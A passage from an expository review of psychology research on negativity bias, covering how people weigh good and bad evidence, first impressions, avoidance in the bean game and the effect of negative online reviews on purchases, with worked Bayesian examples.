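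Across three reanalyses and two new experiments, bad items affected later good items more than good items affected later bad ones. This happened both when people had to combine the items and when they were supposed to judge only the second. Having people judge each item alone doesn't ensure that the good and bad items are equally strong, so a poor match could produce the same pattern in any one experiment. A poor match is less likely to explain all five sets of results, which came from different tasks and materials.

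### Matching by money or by likelihood ratio

Gains and losses of money can be compared objectively, because both can be exactly $100. Baumeister and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people expected to be more upset by losing a sum than pleased by gaining it. But Rozin and Royzman report that they did not reliably find this difference for plain gains and losses of money in their own unpublished data. The evidence from possessions is more robust. People who have just been given an object at random often want about twice as much to give it up as others would pay to get it.

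Losing a sum of money can matter more than gaining the same sum, even to someone with no special dislike of losses. If a person has $1,000 and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, losing $100 matters about 11% more than gaining $100. Asking about money can also hide a negativity effect, because people tend to calculate. When Rozin and Royzman asked people for the overall value of losing $100 and gaining $100, most gave the obvious answer of zero. These comparisons also show how much people mind a bad outcome, not how much weight they give bad evidence, such as a negative review, when they judge a product.

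Matching good and bad evidence by likelihood ratio comes closest to the definition of equally strong evidence, and experimenters can set these ratios exactly in games with cards or share prices. The share-price experiment described earlier gives little sign that bad surprises weigh more than good ones. A fall after a run of rises moved beliefs about as far as a rise after a run of falls. When a run continued, another fall moved beliefs more than another rise, but beliefs in the two cases had not started equally far from 50%.

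As in the belief-adjustment model, a favourable starting belief can produce what looks like a negativity effect, because equally strong good and bad evidence can change a probability by different amounts. If someone who follows Bayes' rule is 80% sure that a product is good, an item that doubles the odds raises the probability by 8.9 points, to 88.9%, while one that halves them lowers it by 13.3 points, to 66.7%. Experimenters testing for a negativity effect should therefore compare changes in log-odds or use people who start at 50%.

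Fixed likelihood ratios also remove a possible cause of the negativity effect. Outside a game, bad evidence may count more because it is usually more informative. If so, cards designed to be equally informative should produce no negativity effect, but that result would not show that people treat good and bad behaviour alike.

### Dishonest acts and clever acts

In 1989 John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed that bad behaviour counts more because it is more diagnostic. Dishonest people often tell the truth, so an honest act is only weak evidence that someone is honest. Honest people rarely cheat, so a dishonest act is stronger evidence that someone is dishonest. For ability, a good performance should be more diagnostic than a bad one, because anyone can do badly but only able people can perform brilliantly.

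The made-up probabilities below illustrate this for someone who has a chance to cheat without being caught and for someone who attempts a very difficult problem.

| What the person does | Chance if honest or able | Chance if dishonest or less able | Effect on the odds that the person is honest or able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not cheat | 98% | 70% | Multiplied by 1.4 |
| Cheats | 2% | 30% | Divided by 15 |
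| Solves the problem | 30% | 2% | Multiplied by 15 |
| Fails to solve it | 70% | 98% | Divided by 1.4 |

Starting from even odds, one honest act raises the probability that the person is honest to 58%, while one act of cheating lowers it to 6%. Each honest act multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.4 and the act of cheating divides them by 15, so it takes about eight honest acts to make up for the cheating (1.4⁸ is just under 15). Someone who weighs the evidence this way is applying Bayes' rule and has no special sensitivity to bad news.

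For ability, the same numbers apply in reverse. One success and three failures multiply the odds by 15 ÷ 1.4³, or about 5.5, giving an 85% probability that the person is able. Similarly, participants in Skowronski and Carlston's 1992 study still considered a person intelligent after one highly intelligent act and three stupid ones. Dishonest acts, by contrast, influenced impressions more than honest ones. This reversal is strong evidence for their explanation, because a general tendency to give bad items more weight would have applied to judgements of both intelligence and honesty.

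Diagnosticity may not be the whole explanation. In 1992, Martijn and colleagues asked people for overall impressions and found that bad information counted more than good for both ability and morality. Combinations such as "incorruptible and stupid" made a worse impression than the average of their parts. Baumeister and colleagues take this to mean that bad information has an effect beyond its diagnosticity.

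The difference may come from the question people were asked. According to Baumeister and colleagues, Skowronski and Carlston asked people in their 1987 experiments to predict how the person would behave in future, and a stupid act is weak evidence about whether someone will do something clever tomorrow. It may be better evidence about whether they would be pleasant to work with. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how diagnostic each act is for the question they ask. Bad information could also count more in an overall verdict if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, even when the information is no more diagnostic.

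### Rarity and similarity

Another explanation is that people may pay close attention to bad information because it is often distinctive and unusual, not simply because it is bad, as Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds* explains. *Negativity bias, positivity bias, and valence asymmetries* (Unkelbach, Alves and Koch, 2020), a review of how people process good and bad information differently, argues that good information is more common and good things resemble one another, while bad things are rarer and more varied.

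Similarity between pieces of evidence can affect their weight as well as the attention they get. Suppose a person is described as kind and friendly, but also lazy and jealous, and the odds that you will like them start out even. "Kind" doubles the odds. Most kind people are also friendly, so "friendly" adds little and multiplies the odds by only 1.2. "Lazy" and "jealous" have less in common, so each halves the odds. The final odds are 2 × 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.6, a probability of about 38%. The bad traits outweigh the good ones because the good ones overlap, even though "kind", "lazy" and "jealous" are equally strong.

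This account predicts that good things have more impact than bad ones when the good things are rare. *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias* (Unkelbach, Koch and Alves, 2021) discusses work by Shin and Niv, who explained both negativity and positivity biases in social evaluations by how rare and diverse events are. Diagnosticity often makes the same prediction, since an act that both honest and dishonest people commonly perform is weak evidence of whether someone is honest.

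A direct test used evaluative conditioning, in which a neutral thing becomes more or less likeable when it is paired with something good or bad. Rozin and Royzman thought early research showed stronger effects for bad pairings, but noted that no one had tested the difference directly. Sperlich and Unkelbach (2025), in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reanalysed data from a meta-analysis and found no evidence of a negativity bias. They point out that these experiments usually present equal numbers of good and bad items, whereas bad things are rarer in everyday life.

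In preregistered studies with 785 people, good and bad items appeared at different rates, and whichever kind was rare had the stronger effect. In further studies, 1,200 people judged groups in which one member appeared with something bad and four with something good, or the reverse. The single pairing influenced ratings of the group as much as the four pairings did, whether the rare item was good or bad.

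These results are good evidence that rarity can give an item more impact, and Sperlich and Zorn (2026) use them in *Negativity Bias* to argue that evolution does not fully explain the bias. The results are less informative about how people weigh mixed evidence, because conditioning studies usually pair each neutral thing with either good or bad items, not both. Lupfer and colleagues also found no negativity bias when good and bad items were not mixed.

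Variety makes bad information more useful for some judgements but not for others. In *How People's Positive Versus Negative Attributes Shape Impression Formation and Person Perception*, Zorn (2025) found that bad traits were more informative than good ones for decisions about whom to date. But people thought they learned more about someone from that person's likes than from their dislikes, and they preferred those who shared their likes to those who shared their dislikes. Zorn attributes both findings to the greater diversity of negative things. Because this explanation covers opposite results, it needs to include a way to predict which one will occur.

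A large body of evidence from real encounters still shows a negativity effect. Zorn cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Paolini and colleagues, who found that bad contact with members of another group increased prejudice more than good contact reduced it. But good and bad encounters in real life are hard to match for strength. Hostile encounters may be both rarer and more extreme than pleasant ones, so any of the causes discussed here could explain the result.

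*Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) describes negativity bias as widely observed but theoretically contested, and sets out a formal account that combines an inborn sensitivity to bad things with the effects of the environment. Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015) report that people differ in how they weigh good against bad, and that some give more weight to the good.

### Good news about one's own future

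When people judge their own future, good news can count more than bad. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, asked 27 people about 80 unpleasant events, such as cancer and car theft. For each event, participants estimated how often it happens to people like them, then their own lifetime risk. They then saw a figure for the average risk and estimated their own risk again. The news was good if the figure was lower than they had expected and bad if it was higher.

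On average, participants lowered their estimates of their own risk by 7.53 points after good news and raised them by 6.45 points after bad news. The bad news was, if anything, slightly stronger, since its figures differed from participants' expectations by 13.86 points, compared with 13.45 for the good news.

But equally surprising news doesn't always justify an equally large update. In 2016 Shah and colleagues criticised earlier studies of this kind, arguing that the size of the probabilities and people's knowledge of their own risk could explain the difference. Suppose you put the average risk of a disease at 40% and your own at 60%, because it runs in your family. If you keep the ratio between your odds and the average odds the same, learning that the average is 25% should lower your own risk to 43%, and learning that it is 55% should raise your risk to 73%. The surprise is 15 points either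 way, but the good news moves your estimate by 17 points and the bad news by only 13, so you would look optimistic even though you had followed Bayes' rule.

For someone who puts their own risk at 20%, the difference is reversed, and the same two figures should lower that estimate by about 9 points or raise it by about 11. Comparing raw updates can therefore create an apparent bias towards good news or hide a real one.

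Kuzmanovic and Rigoux tried to deal with this problem by secretly adjusting the average risks and assigning events at random to good or bad news, so that what people knew about each event should balance out. They also compared each person's answers with a Bayesian calculation that took personal risk into account. Updates after bad news fell further short of this benchmark than updates after good news did.

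A rough check with the average estimates supports this conclusion. They imply Bayesian updates of about 12.7 points for good news and 13.7 for bad news, so participants responded too little to both, especially bad news. The criticism therefore doesn't seem to explain this result, although the sample was small and the two average updates were only about one point apart. All 80 events were also unpleasant, so good news was always a lower number than expected. Testing pleasant events would show whether participants favour good news or react more strongly to lower numbers.

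The effect also seems to depend on circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 people tested outside the pandemic emergency in France with 65 tested during it. The tendency to update more on good news than on bad was present in the group tested in October 2019, faded in the groups tested in spring 2020 and May 2021, and was present again in the group tested in June 2022. People tested during the emergency responded less to good news, by about half a standard deviation, but their response to bad news was not reliably different.

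These groups were not randomly assigned, but 28 people who did the task both before and during the pandemic showed the same change. Practice could have contributed to their change, since the pandemic test always came later. The bias may have weakened rather than disappeared. When Khalid and colleagues fitted a learning model to all 123 participants, those tested during the pandemic still learned more from good news than from bad, but by a smaller margin.

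Burns and colleagues suggest that personal relevance may explain why people discount bad news in this task but give bad items extra weight in many others. People have a reason to want good news about their own health to be true, but they usually have no such stake in a stranger's honesty. The two lines of research also use different kinds of evidence, with published risks given as numbers in one and acts such as a stranger's lie in the other. A fairer comparison would give people equally diagnostic good and bad evidence, in the same form, about themselves and about someone else.

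## Is a bad first impression harder to overturn than a good one?

When early evidence and bad evidence both get extra weight, a bad beginning does more damage than either effect would do alone. That can look like a special staying power of bad first impressions even when there is none. Take the earlier four-item example, with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 by position, and count each unfavourable item 1.5 times. In log-odds, the favourable-first order comes to

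1 + 0.8 − 1.5 × (0.64 + 0.512) = 0.07

and the unfavourable-first order comes to

−1.5 × (1 + 0.8) + 0.64 + 0.512 = −1.55

These totals correspond to probabilities of 51% and 25%. After the first two items, the probability is 78% with a good first impression and 13% with a bad one. The later items then lower the first figure by about 26 points but raise the second by only 12, even though a bad item counts exactly 1.5 times as much as a good one in every position.

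If order and valence truly interacted, coming early would increase the weight of unfavourable items by a larger factor than the weight of favourable ones. Suppose unfavourable items count 1.5 times when they come late but twice when they come early. The favourable-first order still ends at 51%, but the unfavourable-first order now ends at 15%.

A reversal design can't detect this, because it gives only two verdicts. The 51% and 15% could also result if bad items counted double in every position and the position weights fell more steeply. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to place good items early and late among neutral ones, do the same with bad items, and compare the four weights.

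Most experiments on this question create an impression, contradict it and measure how far it moves. They therefore compare the effect of late bad evidence on a good impression with the effect of late good evidence on a bad one. An ordinary negativity effect, in which bad evidence counts for more than good whenever it arrives, is enough to make good impressions look easier to overturn.

### Contradicting an impression

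Psychologists have studied this question since at least 1967, when Briscoe, Woodyard and Shaw published *Personality impression change as a function of the favorableness of first impressions*, which examined how a favourable or unfavourable start affects later change. In 1986 Glenn Reeder and Michael Coovert found that immoral behaviour changed the impression of a moral person more than moral behaviour changed the impression of an immoral one. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) cite Reeder and Coovert's study among the evidence that it is easier to make someone look worse than better.

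In 2015, Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson found that a single appalling act could completely reverse a good impression that people had formed of a man minutes earlier, as shown by implicit measures of liking. This happened only if he had done it himself and was not merely associated with it. Bad impressions were less likely to reverse, but the good acts were probably less diagnostic, because it is hard to think of a good deed that reveals as much about someone as an atrocity does. Such quick reversals also may not last. *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* notes that changes in implicit impressions have often worn off within hours or days.

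In 2016, Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien studied how much change people need to see before they decide that someone has become a better or worse person. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes one of their experiments, about an office worker called Barbara who sometimes held doors and complimented people, and at other times jumped queues and gossiped. Participants imagined that her behaviour had improved or worsened, and judged how many weeks this had to continue before she had changed as a person. They needed only a few bad acts to decide that she had become worse, but many good ones to decide that she had become better.

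Chicago Booth suggests that this helps explain why people refuse a second chance to someone who made a bad first impression. The experiment with Barbara shows that bad acts count for more than good ones, but it doesn't show that bad first impressions are harder to overturn, because her behaviour was mixed at the start, whether it later improved or worsened. If bad acts count 1.5 times as much as good ones, it takes three good acts to cancel two bad ones, even if order makes no difference.

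### Uncertain beliefs about bad people

In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) matched good and bad behaviour much more closely and reached a very different conclusion. Participants followed two simulated people who repeatedly chose whether to give someone else additional painful electric shocks for more money. The "good" one wanted £2.40 for each extra shock, and the "bad" one wanted £0.43. Participants predicted each choice and immediately learned whether they were right. After every third choice, they rated the person from nasty to nice and, in most of the studies, how uncertain they were.

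The researchers designed the choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well about both people, but participants were less sure about the bad one. Among 163 people in the second study, the average uncertainty rating was 33 for the bad person and 24 for the good one. Their impressions of the bad person also changed more between ratings, by 9.8 points compared with 7.9 for the good person. This difference was not reliable in two of the other studies, but it was reliable when the researchers pooled the results.

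Uncertainty matters because of how a Bayesian learner updates:

change in belief = learning rate × surprise

The learning rate is higher when the learner is less certain, so the same surprising act should change an uncertain belief more. On this account, a bad impression should be easier to correct than a good one. In a comment on the study, *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, Todorov (2018) accepts that people often condemn someone for a single immoral act, but adds that they remain more open to reconsidering.

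Siegel and colleagues attribute the extra uncertainty to threat, which they think makes people more alert and keeps their beliefs unsettled. To test whether this uncertainty was specific to morality, they had 109 people judge the shock-givers and another 111 judge two basketball players, one poor and one good. People were no less certain about the poor player than about the good one.

The average ratings from this study suggest a more mundane explanation for part of the result:

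| Person judged | Final rating (0 to 100) | Distance from the midpoint | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad shock-giver | 36 | 14 | 29 |
| Good shock-giver | 77 | 27 | 24 |
| Poor basketball player | 15 | 35 | 18 |
| Good basketball player | 79 | 29 | 21 |

People were less certain when their ratings were closer to the middle. The "bad" person came across as only moderately nasty, and people may feel less sure about someone they find hard to classify. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bad person also stood out in a learning model fitted to participants' predictions rather than their ratings. In another study, 189 people judged the morality and basketball skill of the same two people, who were about equally good at basketball. Participants were slightly less certain about the bad person's skill as well (28.9 compared with 27.3).

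Another possible explanation is that the bad person surprised participants more because people expect decent behaviour. The researchers asked 30 other people to predict what most people would choose, and their predictions fell roughly midway between the two characters' choices. The sample was small, but the difference in uncertainty also appeared in a later experiment in which participants were told how the average person behaved.

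### When a good person gets worse and a bad one improves

That later experiment is the closest Siegel and colleagues came to a direct test. Each of 364 participants saw one person, good or bad, make 36 choices, and in the last six that person behaved better or worse than before. Ratings changed by an average of 22.1 points when behaviour worsened and 11.5 when it improved, which looks like the usual negativity effect. They also changed more for the bad person (19.0) than for the good one (14.9). This was mainly because people revised their view of the bad person more when behaviour improved, but not when it worsened.

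The researchers take this as a sign that people can forgive quickly, but a person already seen as nice has little room to seem nicer. In the other studies, the good person's final rating was about 80 out of 100, which leaves at most 20 points to gain.

A better test of whether bad impressions are harder to overturn is to compare the bad person who improved with the good person who got worse, because both ended up behaving like the average person. If the groups were about the same size, the published averages imply that the good person lost 6 or 7 points more than the bad one gained. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* cites the experiment as evidence that good impressions fall more readily than bad ones rise, apparently on the basis of this comparison.

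Even this difference is ambiguous. If the impressions started where they ended in the other studies, the good one was much further from the midpoint than the bad one, so it had further to fall before it matched the new behaviour. The experiment can therefore seem to support either side, depending on which groups one compares, and it doesn't establish that either kind of impression is harder to overturn.

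The study suggests how people might revise good and bad impressions differently. Participants were uncertain about the bad person from the start and remained so after the behaviour changed. They were more confident about the good person until the behaviour got worse, when their uncertainty rose. Those who became more uncertain also changed their ratings more (a correlation of 0.42). People may therefore hold a good impression firmly but give it up quickly once something contradicts it.

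### Extreme acts, kinds of trait and kinds of measure

Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies measure different things. Some measure how much an impression fluctuates from day to day, others how much it changes in total after someone's behaviour reverses, and others how many good acts it takes before people say that someone has changed. Measuring choices may give yet another result. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of biased impression formation in lonely individuals*, 35 people decided whether to follow two advisers, one honest at first and the other dishonest. The study reports that people began following the dishonest adviser once that adviser became honest, but kept following the honest one after that adviser became dishonest. This agrees only weakly with Siegel and colleagues, because people did follow the formerly honest adviser somewhat less. That drop was not statistically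 significant (p = 0.105), but in such a small group this is not evidence that there was no drop.

The extremity of the behaviour is another plausible cause. As Scientific American's *Bad First Impressions Are Not Set in Stone* points out, earlier studies often compared rare, shocking deeds, such as selling drugs to children, with ordinary kindnesses, such as sharing an umbrella. Accepting money to give someone a painful but harmless shock is much milder than selling drugs to children, and Siegel and colleagues say they do not know whether their results extend to assault or murder. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* finds that the usual asymmetry holds for extreme moral behaviour but reverses for moderate behaviour, because people expect a fair person to be a little unfair now and then. If participants brought that expectation to the shock task, they may have treated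 the bad person's choices as less revealing than they were, which would also have left them less certain.

The type of trait also matters in some studies. Kammrath, Ames and Scholer, in *Keeping up impressions*, found different patterns of change across the "Big Five" personality traits even when people saw comparable samples of behaviour. For extraversion and openness, good first impressions resisted change more than bad ones. But *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* found little evidence for the standard prediction that bad behaviour counts more for warmth and good behaviour counts more for competence. None of these comparisons varies extremity, trait and measure together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

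Everyday impressions may also depend more on changes in the information people receive than on their first impression. According to *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, people revised their impressions only when the ratio of good to bad information changed, and the contrast with earlier information exaggerated the revision. That would help a bad impression recover if the person who holds it receives some good information.

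### Avoidance and missing feedback

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose whom to see again and which restaurants to go back to, and they tend to avoid people and places that have disappointed them. Denrell argues that this makes bad first impressions more stable than good ones, because people who stay away miss the experience that could correct their impression.

Suppose 100 people each try a good restaurant and another 100 each try a bad one. The good restaurants serve a good meal 80% of the time and the bad ones 20% of the time. Everyone starts with even odds and follows Bayes' rule, so a good meal multiplies the odds that the restaurant is good by 4, and a bad meal divides them by 4. After one visit, 20 people have had a bad meal at a good restaurant and think there is a 20% chance it is good. Another 20 have had a good meal at a bad restaurant and put the chance at 80%.

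Now suppose people return only if they liked the meal. Of the 20 who overrate a bad restaurant, 16 get a bad meal the second time and drop back to 50%, so only 4 still overrate it. The 20 who underrate a good restaurant never go back, so all of them still underrate it. If they had returned, 16 would have moved back to 50% as well.

Order and valence interact in this example even though nobody gives extra weight to bad meals or to early ones. Someone who would get a good meal and then a bad one eats both and ends at 50%, while someone who would get them in reverse stops after the bad meal and stays at 20%. A normal reversal design rules this out by showing everyone every item. Siegel's participants likewise had to keep watching the bad person, whatever they thought of him. In a separate game, where they could choose how much money to entrust to each person, they gave the bad one about half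 as much as the good one. In real life, that caution would give a bad person fewer chances to prove trustworthy.

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) tested the role of avoidance with a computer game about beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and eating one either added 10 units of energy or took 10 away. Players saw 36 beans three times each and learned what a bean did only if they ate it. When 88 students later sorted the beans into good and bad without feedback, they got 77% of the bad beans right but only 61% of the good ones. During the game, they had eaten fewer and fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate stayed about the same.

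To test whether players had paid more attention to losses, the researchers ran a version with 208 students in which half also learned what each rejected bean would have done. The difference between good and bad beans disappeared in this group and remained large in the other. This is strong evidence that the difference came from missing feedback, since greater attention to losses should have produced it in both groups. Whether the instructions stressed winning points or not losing them had no effect.

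In two further experiments, Fazio and colleagues encouraged some players to take more chances. In one, either good beans earned 10 points and bad ones lost 2, or good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10. Players accepted 73% of the beans when the losses were small and 63% when they were large, and those who accepted more showed a smaller gap between good and bad beans. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues explored the same idea with a neural network trained to tell good inputs from bad ones. Inputs wrongly learned as bad also stayed misclassified for longer than those wrongly learned as good, even though a network has no fear of losses.

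Players in the bean game also judged beans they had never seen, and they tended to call a new bean bad even if it was equally similar to a good bean and a bad one. Players who had received feedback on every bean did this too, which avoidance does not explain. So people can lean towards the bad when they judge something unfamiliar, even if they have learned equally well about good and bad things.

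Denrell's account also predicts that a bad first impression should fade when people can't easily avoid the person or place that made it. A diner can stay away from a restaurant for years after one bad meal, but someone who dislikes a colleague at the next desk will probably see them again the next morning.

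## Do the first and the worst reviews change what people buy?

Online reviews can be ordered in three ways. A product page lists them from top to bottom, a single review may put praise before criticism or the reverse, and a product collects its reviews one after another over months or years. Evidence about one of these orders doesn't carry over to the others. The orders can also be hard to separate, because on many shopping sites the top review is the most recent. A shopper who gives that review extra weight shows a primacy effect in reading order, but may do so only because they think recent customers know best what the shop sells now.

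### A page that keeps changing

Bad products get bad reviews, so products with bad reviews could sell poorly even if the reviews had no effect on shoppers. To learn whether reviews put people off, researchers need to compare shoppers who see different reviews of the same product.

Shops that list the newest reviews first divide shoppers, almost by chance, into those who see a particular review and those who don't. Each new review pushes the others down one place and moves the lowest to a second page, which few people open. Suppose a kettle's page has room for five reviews and the third is a one-star complaint. Once three more reviews arrive, the complaint moves to the second page. The average rating still includes it, but only shoppers who came earlier were likely to read it.

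Prasad Vana and Anja Lambrecht used this movement at a British retailer in a 2021 study that focused on favourable reviews. They found that a single review affected purchases even after they accounted for the average rating, and that its position on the page mattered. Varga and Albuquerque (2024), in *The Impact of Negative Reviews on Online Search and Purchase Decisions*, took the same approach to negative reviews, defined as those with three stars or fewer. Their data covered two months of visits in 2015 to a British shop selling technology and home-and-garden goods. Shoppers could see a product's average rating before they opened its page, but they had to scroll down to reach the reviews, and about one in five did so.

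| Negative reviews on the page (up to five reviews displayed) | Visits in which the shopper scrolled to the reviews | Bought the product | Went on to look at a rival product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,761 | 3.0% | 40.8% |
| 1 | 20,472 | 2.5% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 8,909 | 2.0% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 4,190 | 1.5% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 1,229 | 1.2% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 399 | 0.0% | 47.4% |

These raw figures mix good products with bad ones, so Varga and Albuquerque ran a regression that compared each product with itself at different times, holding its price, average rating and number of reviews constant. Having at least one negative review on the page lowered the chance of a purchase by 1.17 percentage points, or 41.8%. The other four fifths of visitors never scrolled down. If they were unaffected, total demand fell by about 8.4%.

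The 41.8% is probably too high as a general figure. The regression has separate terms for pages on which the newest negative review was in second, third, fourth or fifth place, so the main estimate applies only to pages with a negative review at the very top. The estimates for the other places are mostly smaller. If the newest negative review were equally common in all five places, the average drop would be about 26%, close to the researchers' own figure of 27% for each additional negative review. That would reduce total demand by about 5%, which is still a large effect for one customer's opinion.

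The change in average rating can't account for the drop in sales. The visits in this analysis were to products with an average of 122 reviews and a rating of 4.21, and adding a one-star review to such a product lowers its rating by less than 0.03 stars. A problem that reached shoppers in some other way, such as late deliveries, could have caused both the bad review and the drop in sales. To check, the researchers tested whether sales were also lower in the week before a negative review appeared. They found no detectable drop, which suggests that shoppers were reacting to the review rather than the underlying problem.

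The average rating already includes the bad review, so a shopper who has considered the average has reason to give that review extra weight only if its text adds something. Shoppers did seem to respond to the text. Varga and Albuquerque used software to sort the negative reviews by topic. Each additional complaint about how a product worked lowered the chance of a purchase by 0.82 points, and each complaint about customer service lowered it by 0.69. Complaints about matters of taste, such as colour or design, lowered it by only 0.08 each, although these reviews gave nearly as few stars as those about function (1.76 on average, compared with 1.65). Shoppers may give complaints about taste less weight because their own tastes may differ from the reviewer's, whereas a product that doesn't work is bad for everybody.

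This fits the idea that people weigh bad evidence by how diagnostic it is, though the statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. Only the estimate for function is reliably different from zero, but it is not reliably different from the estimate for taste. The difference between them is about 0.74 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.42 if the two estimates are independent. The same problem affects the finding that negative reviews hurt practical products, such as washing machines, but not products bought for pleasure, such as headphones. Those estimates were 0.74 and 0.32 points, too close to tell apart with data this noisy.

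Negative reviews also reduced purchases more for products with high average ratings. Each one lowered the chance of a purchase by 0.97 percentage points for products rated above the median and by 0.34 for those below it. Varga and Albuquerque explain this difference as a contrast effect. It could also arise if people were more likely to buy the highly rated products in the first place, because an equal proportional drop would then be larger in percentage points.

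### Read or merely displayed?

Varga and Albuquerque found no evidence that the position of the newest negative review mattered once they accounted for the number of negative reviews, but their estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did. A lone negative review lowered the chance of a purchase by 0.93 points in first place and by 0.45 points in fifth, but the difference of 0.48 has a standard error of 0.54. The true effect in fifth place could therefore be as large as in first place, or zero.

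Even a precise estimate would not show how much weight shoppers give to reviews in different places. The shop's records show who scrolled down to the reviews, but not which of the five each person read. What the researchers can measure is

effect on sales = share of shoppers who read the review × effect on those who read it

Suppose a negative review lowers the chance of a purchase by one percentage point for anyone who reads it, wherever it appears. If 90% of people read the top review and 45% read the fifth, the review lowers the overall purchase rate by 0.9 points in the top position and 0.45 points in the fifth. This almost exactly matches the pattern above, even though no one gives early reviews more weight. A position effect in sales data can therefore come entirely from which reviews people saw. Scrolling alone makes a fivefold difference, because a review further down the page has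 no direct effect on the four fifths of visitors who stay at the top.

Bad reviews also affect whether people keep reading. Shoppers who saw four or five negative reviews were 9.5 percentage points less likely to open the second page of reviews than those who saw only favourable ones, and 11.1 points more likely to look at a rival product. A single negative review raised the chance of looking at a rival by 3.9 points, or about a tenth, but had no reliable effect on opening the second page. Shoppers seem to drop a product instead of looking for evidence in its favour, much as an observer who decides early ignores later evidence.

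These data also don't measure a negativity effect, although Varga and Albuquerque start from research on it. Their regression compares a page that contains a negative review with one that has a favourable review in the same slot. If sales differ by 0.6 points, the bad review may have put people off, the good one may have attracted them, or both may have happened. Separating the two effects would require a page with a neutral review in that slot.

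The natural experiment identifies the effect of displaying one review instead of another to people who get as far as the reviews, which is what retailers want to know. To find out how people weigh what they have read, researchers have to control which reviews people read.

### Reversing the reviews on purpose

Li, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Physician Review Websites*, showed 500 people a mock web page about a family doctor, with six patient reviews. The researchers made a favourable and a negative version of each review by swapping a few key words for their opposites, such as "very caring" for "very uncaring". In ten of the 12 conditions, between one and five reviews were negative, and these came either before or after all the favourable ones. In the other two, all six reviews agreed. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to choose this doctor or recommend him to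 a family member.

People were less willing when the negative reviews came first (an average of 2.53, compared with 2.75 when they came last). The belief-adjustment model predicts this primacy effect when items are short and simple and people make a single judgement at the end, but the effect was small (d = 0.19). The evidence for it is also weak, because Li and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have put the result just short of statistical significance.

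The number of negative reviews explained 49% of the variation in people's answers, while the order of the reviews explained 1%. Changing one of the six patient reviews from good to bad lowered willingness by about half a point, more than twice as much as putting all the bad reviews first instead of last.

The results also showed little evidence that bad reviews counted for more than good ones. If people had averaged the six reviews but given each bad one double weight, one bad review would have moved their willingness 29% of the way from its highest level to its lowest, and three would have moved it 67%. With equal weights, the figures would have been 17% and 50%. Li and colleagues had considered that each further bad review might do less damage than the one before, but they found no reliable departure from a straight line. In the trait-word experiments, by contrast, mixed descriptions made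 a worse impression than the average of their parts. The matched wording may partly explain the difference, since "caring" and "uncaring" are closer to being equal opposites than most pairs of traits.

The researchers treated the reviews at the top of the page as the most recent. If participants did too, a page with the bad reviews first described a doctor who had been getting worse, which is a good reason to avoid that doctor. Participants who seemed to give more weight to the reviews they read first could have been sensibly giving more weight to the most recent ones.

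Coker (2012), *Seeking the opinions of others online*, found that people thought better of a hotel after reading its reviews from positive to negative than after reading the same reviews from negative to positive. Jarrett (2012), *The psychology of online reviews*, reports that the participants were 280 students who read five TripAdvisor reviews of a hotel in Los Angeles. Those who read the positive reviews first still thought better of the hotel when dates on the reviews suggested it had got worse over the past year. Concern about the hotel's present state should have made them more critical, because the bad reviews they read last were also the most recent, so a primacy effect in reading order is the better explanation.

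Coker also concluded that early praise lasts longer than early blame. The evidence comes from another experiment, because reversing the hotel reviews gives only the net difference between the two orders. In this experiment, 76 students read only good facts about one fictional coffee brand and only bad facts about another. A research assistant then told them that the fact sheets had been mislabelled and that each described the other brand. Compared with a control group that received no correction, the students judged the brand they had first seen praised too favourably, but their opinion of the brand they had first seen criticised recovered fully.

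These results are the opposite of what we would expect if bad first impressions were especially hard to overturn. But the students had to disregard facts that had turned out to be wrong, whereas someone reading mixed reviews has to combine facts that may all be right. People may find it hard to disregard praise without giving it extra weight when they combine it with criticism. The results still suggest that the first unfavourable thing people hear about a brand need not have a lasting effect on their opinion of it.

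*The impact of mixed eWOM sequence on brand attitude change* reports a similar result for Americans, whose attitudes to a brand changed more when negative comments came before positive ones than in the opposite order. (eWOM, or electronic word of mouth, is the marketing term for online reviews and comments.) South Koreans showed no significant difference. So neither group showed any sign of being slower to warm to a brand than to turn against it.

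### Criticism before praise in the same review

The favourable-first advantage seems to reverse when the good and bad points come from one person. Wang, Zhong and Liu (2022), in *Let criticism take precedence*, compared reviews that had the same content in a different order. In two experiments and a sentiment analysis of reviews, they found that readers responded better and were more willing to buy when criticism came before praise rather than after it. The effect was weaker when the review included pictures.

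Wang and colleagues explain this by credibility rather than recency. A reviewer who opens with a complaint seems honest, so readers put more trust in the praise that follows. One customer's criticism doesn't make another customer seem honest, which may be why the same order does not help a hotel or a doctor with reviews from several people.

A much larger study found that the best order depended on how highly the reviewer had rated the product. In *The role of review structure in perceived helpfulness*, Luan and Kim (2026) analysed 195,675 Amazon reviews of 5,487 products. They divided each review into a beginning, a middle and an end, scored the tone of each part, and examined how the opening tone and the change in tone over the rest of the review related to the number of readers who had voted the review helpful.

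| Rating given in the review | Most helpful reviews | Least helpful reviews |
|---|---|---|
| High | Became more positive, however they began | Began negatively and became more negative |
| Average | Became more negative, however they began | Began negatively and became more positive |
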